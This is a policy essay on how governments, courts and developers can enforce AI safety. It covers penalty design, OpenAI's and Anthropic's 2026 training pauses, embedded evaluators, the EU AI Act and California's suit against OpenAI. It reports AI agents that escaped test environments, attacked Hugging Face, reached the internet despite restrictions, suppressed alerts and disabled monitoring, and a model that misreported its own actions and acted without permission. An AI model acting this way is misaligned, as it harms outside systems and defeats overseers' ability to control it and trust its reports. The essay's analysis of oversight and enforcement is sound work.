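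A government's threats are more believable if it expects to deal with many developers over many years, because carrying them out protects its reputation and warns other developers. It can also make its threats more believable by giving enforcement decisions to someone who doesn't have to attract investment, such as an independent regulator or prosecutor. California has an arrangement of this sort, because voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. Attorney General Bonta sued a San Francisco company in a San Francisco court, so economic ties don't always prevent enforcement.

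Such independence could leave the public worse off in a particular case, because the loss of investment or access that a prosecutor ignores may be real. The argument for accepting that loss is that doing so makes later breaches less likely, but nobody can yet show how large this effect is for AI.

### Starting small and escalating

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different way to make threats believable. Their enforcement pyramid arranges a regulator's options from the mildest and most common, at the bottom, to the harshest and rarest, at the top. The regulator normally starts with persuasion. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. If the company improves, the regulator moves back down.

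For AI agents, enforcement might begin with a demand for an explanation, followed by compulsory monitoring and then an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with standing access to the developer's models, staff and records). More severe steps would be fines, suspending testing and withdrawing a model.

The pyramid deals with two of the problems above. A regulator can easily justify a mild response to an isolated failure, and a mild response is unlikely to drive away a data centre. By the time the regulator imposes a severe penalty, it can show that the company ignored earlier warnings, which makes the penalty easier to defend in court and to the public.

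Escalation can raise the chance of detection as well as the size of the penalty. If the developer that gains $77 million each time it skips its security work has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine must be at least $308 million to deter it, ignoring delay. Suppose instead that the regulator responds to the first breach it discovers with a $20 million fine and an embedded evaluator, who raises the chance of detecting the next breach to 80%. A $100 million fine is then enough to deter the next breach, because the average fine would be $80 million (0.8 × $100 million), more than the developer's gain. However, the average fine for the first breach is only $5 million, so on these figures that breach remains profitable even after allowing for the later gains that the evaluator would prevent.

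The best measured example comes from air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency designates repeat offenders as high priority violators and imposes high fines on them. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses a model of how a plant and the regulator respond to each other to estimate what would happen without this escalation. Pollution damage would be 164% higher if fines stayed the same, and fines would have to be 519% higher to keep damage at its current level.

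These are estimates from a model, and penalties that work on factories may not work on AI developers. A factory makes the same decision about the same equipment year after year, and the regulator can respond to a long record. There are only a few leading AI developers, their models change every few months, and a serious incident may have no close precedent. Still, the result shows how much a regulator might gain by treating a third violation differently from a first.

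Nobody seems to have run a comparable test for AI. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate six AI companies and a regulator that can move from seeking voluntary commitments to commissioning audits and imposing sanctions. But they built the simulation to study how benchmarks should work, and every run they report uses the same regulator settings. In the version with fixed rules, each recent intervention also automatically shifts two percentage points of a company's budget from research to safety, up to a limit of six. A stricter regulator would therefore raise safety spending because the rules require it, so the simulation offers no evidence about deterrence.

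Developers will take a pyramid of penalties seriously only if the regulator can use the top of it. A regulator that can send letters and impose fines of €15 million, but can't suspend anything, has nothing left when a rich company decides to pay rather than change its conduct. A pyramid is also weak if the only step above a warning is a total ban, because the developer can guess that the regulator will hesitate to use it, for the same reasons that governments hesitate over heavy fines. The steps have to be close enough together that each is a plausible response to the failure of the one before.

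The regulator also needs a record of each developer's past incidents. It can't treat an incident as the developer's third if the first two went to another agency or were never reported. Published rules on when it will escalate would help too, because a regulator that has announced what happens after a second breach will find it more embarrassing to do nothing. Australia has not yet said what steps its planned regulator would take before imposing a penalty.

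A pyramid is least suited to cases where a developer's first offence is a disaster. If an agent shuts down a hospital network, the regulator can't begin with a letter asking for better monitoring. It needs the power to start near the top of the pyramid, and a rule defining which kinds of incident justify doing so. Without that rule, any developer in this position can argue that it should start at the bottom because this was its first offence.

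## Will a developer keep to the restrictions it places on itself?

A developer can restrict its own models without waiting for a fine or a court order, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did so. No public evidence suggests that either company broke a pause it had announced. But each company decided when its own restrictions ended, and outsiders mostly had to rely on the company's account of what happened while they were in force.

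### Why advance promises are hard to keep

Developers make many of these restrictions in advance, as promises of the form "if our model can do X, we will do Y". They publish them in safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply at each level of risk. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three frameworks. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards weren't good enough. Each developer also said it intended to explore outside oversight, and each could revise its rules as it learned more.

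Promising in advance helps because managers choose the rule before they know which product it will delay, and a worried employee can point to it when a deadline is close.

A developer gives up almost nothing when it promises to pause, but it may give up a great deal when it has to keep the promise. Customers and officials credit it straight away, but the pause may fall in the month when a rival releases a better model. This problem, known as time inconsistency, also affects governments that threaten heavy fines.

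Suppose that a promised pause would cost the developer C, and that going ahead without it would cost the developer an average of H in accidents and their consequences. A developer that cares only about money will pause anyway if C is less than H. The promise matters in the other cases, because the developer also loses trust worth L if outsiders notice that it broke its word, which happens with probability q. It will keep the promise rather than break it when

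C ≤ H + qL.

A pause that lost the four-week lead from the previous section would cost the developer $77 million. If H is $50 million and L is $200 million (both invented), and the chance that anybody notices is 10%, breaking the promise costs an average of $70 million, so the developer carries on. If the chance is 20%, breaking it costs an average of $90 million, so the developer pauses. Better checking can therefore make the same promise believable.

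A developer that can rewrite its own rules can also openly withdraw its promise. If the resulting loss of trust costs only $15 million, the developer will do so, because its total loss of $65 million is less than it would lose by pausing or cheating.

The developer usually also judges whether the condition has been met. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists who reviewed the most serious cases: Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, several councils inside Google, and an OpenAI advisory group that reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. All of these are part of the companies' own governance. OpenAI has promised to respond appropriately, including by slowing or stopping, "whenever we find that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk". That leaves OpenAI to decide what counts as a finding and which risks are unacceptable.

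Even well-meaning staff can misjudge warning signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission well before the July attack. On-call staff later decided that an evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Warnings are much easier to recognise after an incident than before it, so the staff's decision does not imply that they were protecting a release date.

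### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI announced its first large pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI said it did this because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

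OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as its developer intends. The run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI had not said how much evidence would be enough, so nobody outside the company had a measurable condition for judging whether the restart was too early. Shepparton News reported that OpenAI also did not answer when journalists asked when the two weeks had begun.

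Some of the changes OpenAI made during the pause were meant to be permanent. It required stronger isolation for its test environments and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a better promise than most because it calls for a pause even when staff are unsure whether the breach is real.

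OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, much of the document dates from 2023, when such risks were still theoretical. That is a good reason to update it, but a company that revises its thresholds just as a model may have reached the highest one can also loosen them.

### OpenAI's September pause

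Press reports differ on the date of the incident that led to the next pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. OpenAI's report gives 20 September, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Tribune reports that the company later said training had resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which also points to 20 September. NDTV's date is probably a typo for 20 September.

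An agent that was supposed to have no live internet access reached a public chatbot during a training run. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the gap was closed and carried out more red-teaming (staged attacks on its own defences). It also said it would not resume training the model involved.

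These conditions were clearer than August's, but OpenAI again judged for itself whether it had met them. It used teams of its own AI agents to attack the restricted environments, fixed the faults they found and restarted training. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For the 22 days before that, anyone relying on the company's announcements could have believed that the pause was still in force.

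OpenAI's handling of the alert also suggests how a company can miss its own deadline. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule from August covered this alert, as seems likely, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours, less than five weeks after announcing it. The public knows this only because OpenAI reported it, which is to the company's credit.

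The most important lasting change was the ban on live internet access while training frontier models, the most advanced ones. Seven weeks after training resumed, OpenAI still called the ban the responsible approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But it based that view on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so it could relax the ban if it decided that these had improved. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It says that an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" review or oversee these decisions, not that they must.

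### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision separate from the training pause. The blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. She said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so it gave up one release without writing off the whole investment.

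Altman described the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, the cancellation is weaker evidence of self-restraint than it first appears. A company has a commercial reason not to sell a product that misleads customers about its own work, so H may have been larger than C even without a promise. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI held back a model that customers wanted and only its safety staff distrusted.

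### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge and later pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and openly withdrew a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

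A serious argument for this change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the exception applies when competition is close, which is when a pledge to pause is most needed. A company with a large lead gives up little by pausing and might do so without a pledge.

Anthropic did restrict itself later in the year. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These positions are compatible because the pause covered only some kinds of training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage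 of training for new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it says was unrelated to any security incident.

So Anthropic was willing to pause for weeks without the old pledge, but nobody yet knows whether it would pause for months while OpenAI overtook it.

| Restriction | Who decided | What ended it | Who checked | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI | OpenAI's decision, after two weeks | OpenAI | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
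| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | OpenAI's decision, after repairs and red-teaming | OpenAI, with its own agents | No live internet access in frontier training |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Still cancelled when announced; no condition for reversal | OpenAI's safety staff | OpenAI may reuse the base model |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
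| Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic's revision of its framework | Anyone could read the new version | A weaker pledge that depends on its lead |

### How outsiders can check a change

Outsiders can judge a restart only if the developer has published conditions that it could fail to meet. If the developer promises to confirm that a particular gap is closed, an evaluator can disagree that it is, whereas any amount of evidence would satisfy a promise to "gather more evidence".

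The most direct way to check a repair is to recreate the situations in which the model misbehaved and test it again. OpenAI did this with an earlier internal model that had kept looking for ways to act outside its restricted environment. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company recreated a small set of these situations and said that its new controls caught far more of the unwanted actions. This is useful evidence, but it covers only failures that OpenAI already knew about. The evidence would be stronger if an outsider ran the test and added situations that the developer had not seen.

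A safety case gives an evaluator more to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, and said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

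A written safety case helps with enforcement because it lists what has to be true for the system to be safe. OpenAI's case before the September incident assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When the agent did reach it, the assumption was plainly false, and OpenAI cited this when it paused. But OpenAI had both written and approved the case, and people who overlook a gap when building a system can easily overlook it again when describing the system. Someone else should therefore look for false assumptions before training starts.

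METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did an outside check of this kind on OpenAI's internal monitoring. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI later told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

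The review also can't show whether OpenAI's September repairs worked, because it covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. The reviewers could find out with little effort whether the earlier weaknesses are gone by returning to repeat the original tests.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. METR had more freedom in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how far to trust a censored report without revealing secrets.

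### Have the embedded evaluators started work?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside assessors access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed agreements for a more limited version.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The choice was awkward because Anthropic would pay for the evaluation and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing against other significant commercial ties between evaluators and the developers they assess.

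METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks more independent. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can question them publicly without revealing what was redacted.

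Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity group SecureBio is at that level and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

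- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would notice. It will publish two reports. It can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.
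- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These studies are worthwhile, but the evaluators have less access than an employee would. They can't read OpenAI's internal messaging system, and the company limits whom they may talk to. More importantly for enforcement, thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo could produce an excellent report on deceptive models without learning whether OpenAI kept to its 30-minute rule.

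Evaluators also need a developer's employees to feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. The terms of the agreements support that view, though all three have a grievance against the company.

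Neither company has announced that an evaluator can stop a training run or keep a restriction in place. The evaluators' power comes from what they can see and publish. In the earlier formula, this raises q, the chance that outsiders notice a broken promise.

How much it raises q depends partly on how many people do the checking. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. He is surely right about a full audit, but six people could check a short list of promises, such as keeping frontier training cut off from the internet.

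### How far self-restraint can be trusted

A developer can restrict itself faster than any government can respond, and its employees know the systems best. After containing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its research activities one by one and decided which could safely resume. No regulator in 2026 had the staff or the information to do that within days.

The developers also accepted setbacks. OpenAI says that its new security rules caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that it paused without knowing whether rivals applied comparable standards. Outsiders can't check the claim about cost and delays, but they can see that a planned release did not happen. A cynic might say that both companies wanted to look responsible because they were preparing to sell shares to the public. That motive can still produce restraint, though it may weaken once investors and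 journalists lose interest.

Competition can lead a developer to weaken a practice without announcing a change. In April 2025 City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was giving some evaluators only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI insisted that safety was still a priority and pointed to automated tests. Those tests may have made up for some of the lost time, but OpenAI, which wanted to release sooner, was also deciding whether they were good enough.

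The pauses of 2026 therefore give some reason to trust developers to stop an immediate danger, especially one that has already embarrassed them. They give much less reason to trust developers to keep a restriction that has to last for a year while a rival catches up, because no pause that either company is known to have completed lasted nearly that long.

### Making a promise more binding

A developer could make its promises harder to escape without a new law. It could start by applying the logic of OpenAI's 30-minute rule to whole training programmes as well as single alerts, so that a pause continues until somebody shows that the conditions for lifting it have been met. The developer would announce a restart in advance, perhaps by a week, and an evaluator would publicly assess whether it had met the conditions. In September that would have delayed OpenAI's restart slightly but prevented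 the 22 days in which the public didn't know that training had resumed.

Changes to a safety framework could also take effect only after a delay, say six months, and never apply to a model already in training. A developer could still abandon a bad rule, but not as soon as the rule became expensive. In an emergency, changes that make the rules stricter would need to be exempt.

Evaluators would need explicit permission to check whether the developer keeps its promises, to interview staff privately and to say what they were not allowed to see. METR has asked developers to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly and disclose limits on their access. Someone other than the developer should ideally choose and pay the evaluators, which is easier to arrange if the law requires audits.

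None of this removes the disadvantage of pausing while rivals continue, although an agreement among rivals could reduce it. In the December proposals that InfoCom describes, OpenAI argued for shared standards so that cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage, but did not settle how to enforce them.

A developer can also put more of its promises in documents that a regulator can enforce. OpenAI keeps its main safety framework, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, separate from the governance framework it wrote with California's and the EU's rules in mind. Moving its rules on pausing and restarting into the governance framework would make them much harder to drop quietly.

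## What can regulators and courts order a developer to do?

The European Commission has the broadest powers over AI developers. It can demand records, test a model, take it off the European market and fine its developer without going to a judge first. Lawyers disagree about whether those powers cover internal tests, where the best-known incidents of 2026 happened. American authorities can change how a developer runs its tests, but they usually need a court order or the company's agreement. Neither route had produced an order by early December 2026.

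### Who holds which power

| | European Union | California | New York | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main laws | AI Act | SB 53; unfair competition and nuisance laws | RAISE Act; general law against business fraud and illegality | FTC Act |
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | SB 53 since 1 January 2026; the others for decades | RAISE Act from 1 January 2027; the other for decades | Since 1914; ban on deceptive practices since 1938 |
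| Demand information | Commission | Attorney general, by subpoena | Attorney general, by subpoena | FTC, by its own form of subpoena |
| Inspect a model | Commission, or experts it appoints | Attorney general, by gathering evidence in a lawsuit | Attorney general, by gathering evidence in a lawsuit | FTC, by gathering evidence or under a settlement |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | Commission | Court | Court | FTC or federal court |
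| Fine the developer | Commission | Court | Court | Federal court, usually for breaking an earlier order |
| Order a change in practice | Commission | Court | Court | FTC or federal court |

Illinois's audit law, SB 315, gives some inspection work to outside auditors. An auditor can find that a developer has neglected its safeguards, but someone else has to make the developer restore them. An audit's value therefore depends on which authority reads it and what that authority can do in response.

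Authorities often send a letter before they use any of these powers. By 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The letter did not change OpenAI's tests, but a company that destroys evidence after such a warning will probably weaken its position in any later lawsuit.

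In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent a stronger kind of letter, a cease-and-desist, to another developer, xAI. It demanded that the company immediately stop creating and distributing sexual deepfakes (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A cease-and-desist letter puts a company on notice, but if the company refuses to comply, the attorney general still has to persuade a judge to order it to stop.

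### The EU route, step by step

The Commission has sole power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The Act sets out four main steps.

1. **Information request (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documents and information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. The AI Office may talk to the developer informally first. A formal request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and must warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

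2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the answers aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand technical access, including to source code. It has to consult a board of member states' representatives beforehand.

3. **Requested measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer may offer commitments of its own, which the Commission can make binding.

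4. **Fine (Article 101).** The Commission must first send its preliminary findings to the developer and give it a chance to reply. It can then fine the developer for a deliberate or negligent breach. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Although the first three steps are requests, the Commission can fine a developer that withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. It can also skip steps, so it can fine a developer for breaking the rules without having evaluated the model.

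The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic were still at the first step on 4 December. Constantin reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, which it was in the everyday sense, but the formal proceedings that the press expected were still only planned.

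The requests may not have been aimed specifically at the two companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security (including whether models could break out of their test environments), external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. This looks more like an industry survey, with extra questions for the companies whose agents had escaped.

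If the Commission reaches the third step, its harshest measure, withdrawing a model from sale in Europe, will be poorly suited to these incidents. Withdrawal doesn't stop a test in San Francisco, and it takes the model away from European businesses that did nothing wrong. A developer might change its tests to avoid losing a large number of European customers, but the Commission would have to be willing to carry out the threat.

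Binding commitments look more useful. OpenAI has already banned live internet access during frontier training, but it can lift the ban whenever it likes. If it offered the ban as a commitment and the Commission accepted, the company could no longer lift it on its own.

### Does the AI Act cover internal tests?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. The most natural reading of the text therefore supports lawyers who say that the exemption covers the Hugging Face attack, at least for the unreleased model involved.

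They also have a reasonable policy argument. Developers need to find out what a dangerous model can do before they sell it, and rules written for finished products could make that harder.

The argument for covering events before release starts with Article 55, which requires developers of models that pose a systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The mention of development would have little effect if events before release didn't count. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also support this reading because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, though they don't bind the EU's courts.

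The exemption is even weaker for a model already on sale, because it covers only activity before release. OpenAI could reply that the version it tested was a different model from the one it sold. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models. That allegation hurts OpenAI in California, but it might help the company argue in Brussels that the test version was still in development.

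The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial that somebody runs outside a laboratory to gather data. One could argue that this exception applies to an agent that breaks into a real company, because the agent has reached the real world, but an accidental escape fits the definition badly.

Bloomberg's sources describe a better route for the Commission, which is to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies sell models in Europe and must assess the risks of those models properly. The Commission could argue that the escapes exposed poor assessments and penalise the companies for them, without showing that the Act governed each test. It would still need to connect an incident to a model that the Act covers.

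The Commission's case is therefore fairly strong for released models and weak for a model that never goes on sale. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. If it never sells the model in Europe, the model's tests might stay outside the Act permanently, however dangerous they were. That would be odd, because the owner of a damaged server suffers the same loss whether or not the developer later releases the model.

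*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces problems of this kind to the Act's design. Lawmakers assumed that a deployed AI system would have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and agents that plan and adapt don't fit that assumption. The paper also argues that occasional oversight doesn't equip regulators to step in while an agent is acting. Even if the Commission wins the argument about testing, it will mostly be judging events that ended months earlier.

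### What California is asking for

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two older and much more general laws, so it doesn't depend on whether a test counts as a product. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI broke it by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. The second, public nuisance, covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

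Bonta wants injunctions, civil penalties, the surrender of profits, and the return of any money or property OpenAI gained through unfair competition. Only the injunctions would directly change how OpenAI works.

The caption of the complaint doesn't cite SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. SB 53 could still support the case, since a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice was "unlawful". But it isn't a separate claim, which seems strange at first because SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, compared with $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law. If each of 80 incidents broke SB 53, the maximum would be $80 million, 200 times the $400,000 calculated earlier for two defendants.

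The state probably chose the Unfair Competition Law over SB 53 because a violation of SB 53 would be harder to prove and a win would be less useful. Few of the 80 incidents would meet SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident. SB 53 does penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, and the complaint says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But an unpublished rule about test environments may not be part of that framework. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek only civil penalties. The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge make whatever orders are needed to prevent the practice, which would suit a state that mainly wants OpenAI to change its testing.

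The lawsuit may also help the state get information, because a judge now supervises the exchange of evidence and can order OpenAI to produce documents it does not want to hand over. Bonta's office had already served subpoenas, but according to the complaint, OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively.

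California had some authority over OpenAI even before the attack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays a POLITICO report that Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a binding agreement when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If that account is right, the agreement didn't prevent the attack. A committee that reviews models may never see a fault in the set-up used to test them.

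### Can the state win?

OpenAI's objection that the lawsuit singles it out is unlikely to work as a legal defence, because a company can't excuse an unsafe practice by pointing out that its rivals do the same. The objection is stronger as a policy argument, because an injunction binds only the companies in the case. If OpenAI had to spend months rebuilding its test environments, its rivals could use the time to overtake it.

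OpenAI has a stronger legal argument. Courts grant injunctions to prevent future harm, and OpenAI can say that it has already isolated its tests and extended its monitoring. The state would answer that more than 80 incidents show a pattern. It can also cite OpenAI's own early October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Boone notes that Bonta cites this in the complaint. The report came after the August repairs, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the problem is over.

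The nuisance claim is less predictable. California's local governments used it successfully against companies that had promoted lead paint, but the case began in 2000 and the companies didn't agree to pay the $305 million settlement until 2019. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it feared that such claims would have no limit. OpenAI can make the same objection, since almost any software fault might affect many people.

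Four nonprofits have asked for a much broader order. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same Unfair Competition Law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

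The private suit will be harder to win than the state's. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff has to show that it lost money or property because of the practice, which the attorney general doesn't. A judge would also hesitate to stop five companies' research based on a general consumer statute, whereas telling one company to seal its test environments is a much more ordinary court order.

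### What the FTC's investigation could lead to

The FTC investigation that became public on 30 September covers several developers, so it could in principle lead to similar terms for all of them. For now the agency can only compel answers. Many FTC investigations end without a case, and the agency doesn't have to publish what it learns.

To bring a case, the FTC would have to show that a developer's practices were deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it misleads people about something that matters to their decisions as consumers. The FTC could point to assurances about carefully controlled tests, but it would have to explain why someone choosing a chatbot would care how the company tests its unreleased models. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Hugging Face's users could hardly have avoided the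 attack, so the argument would be about how much it injured them.

If the FTC proved its case, it could impose far-reaching remedies. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled FTC charges that it had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required it to delete the models it had built with those users' photos. This is a precedent for making a company destroy an AI model, but the deception was directly linked to the models because it involved the photos used to build them. The FTC would have trouble showing such a link for a model whose only connection with the offence is that it misbehaved in a test.

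The FTC can normally seek a fine only when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule. A first offence therefore usually brings no fine, and the first case mainly serves to put an order in place.

### How an order becomes a lasting change

Most cases of this kind end in a settlement. In a consent decree, the company accepts terms, usually without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge turns them into a court order. The FTC can issue similar consent orders itself. Both sides avoid years of litigation, and the company may agree to detailed technical rules that a judge would be reluctant to write. The company can't later drop those rules without persuading the court or the agency that circumstances have changed.

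An order has to be precise. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical testing company, to set up a reasonable data-security programme. The court held that the order was unenforceable because it didn't tell the company what to do or stop doing. An order requiring OpenAI to "test its models safely" would have the same defect. An order imposing "no live internet access during frontier training" or the 30-minute rule for alerts would avoid it. OpenAI wrote both of those rules for itself, so it would struggle to argue that they are impossible to follow.

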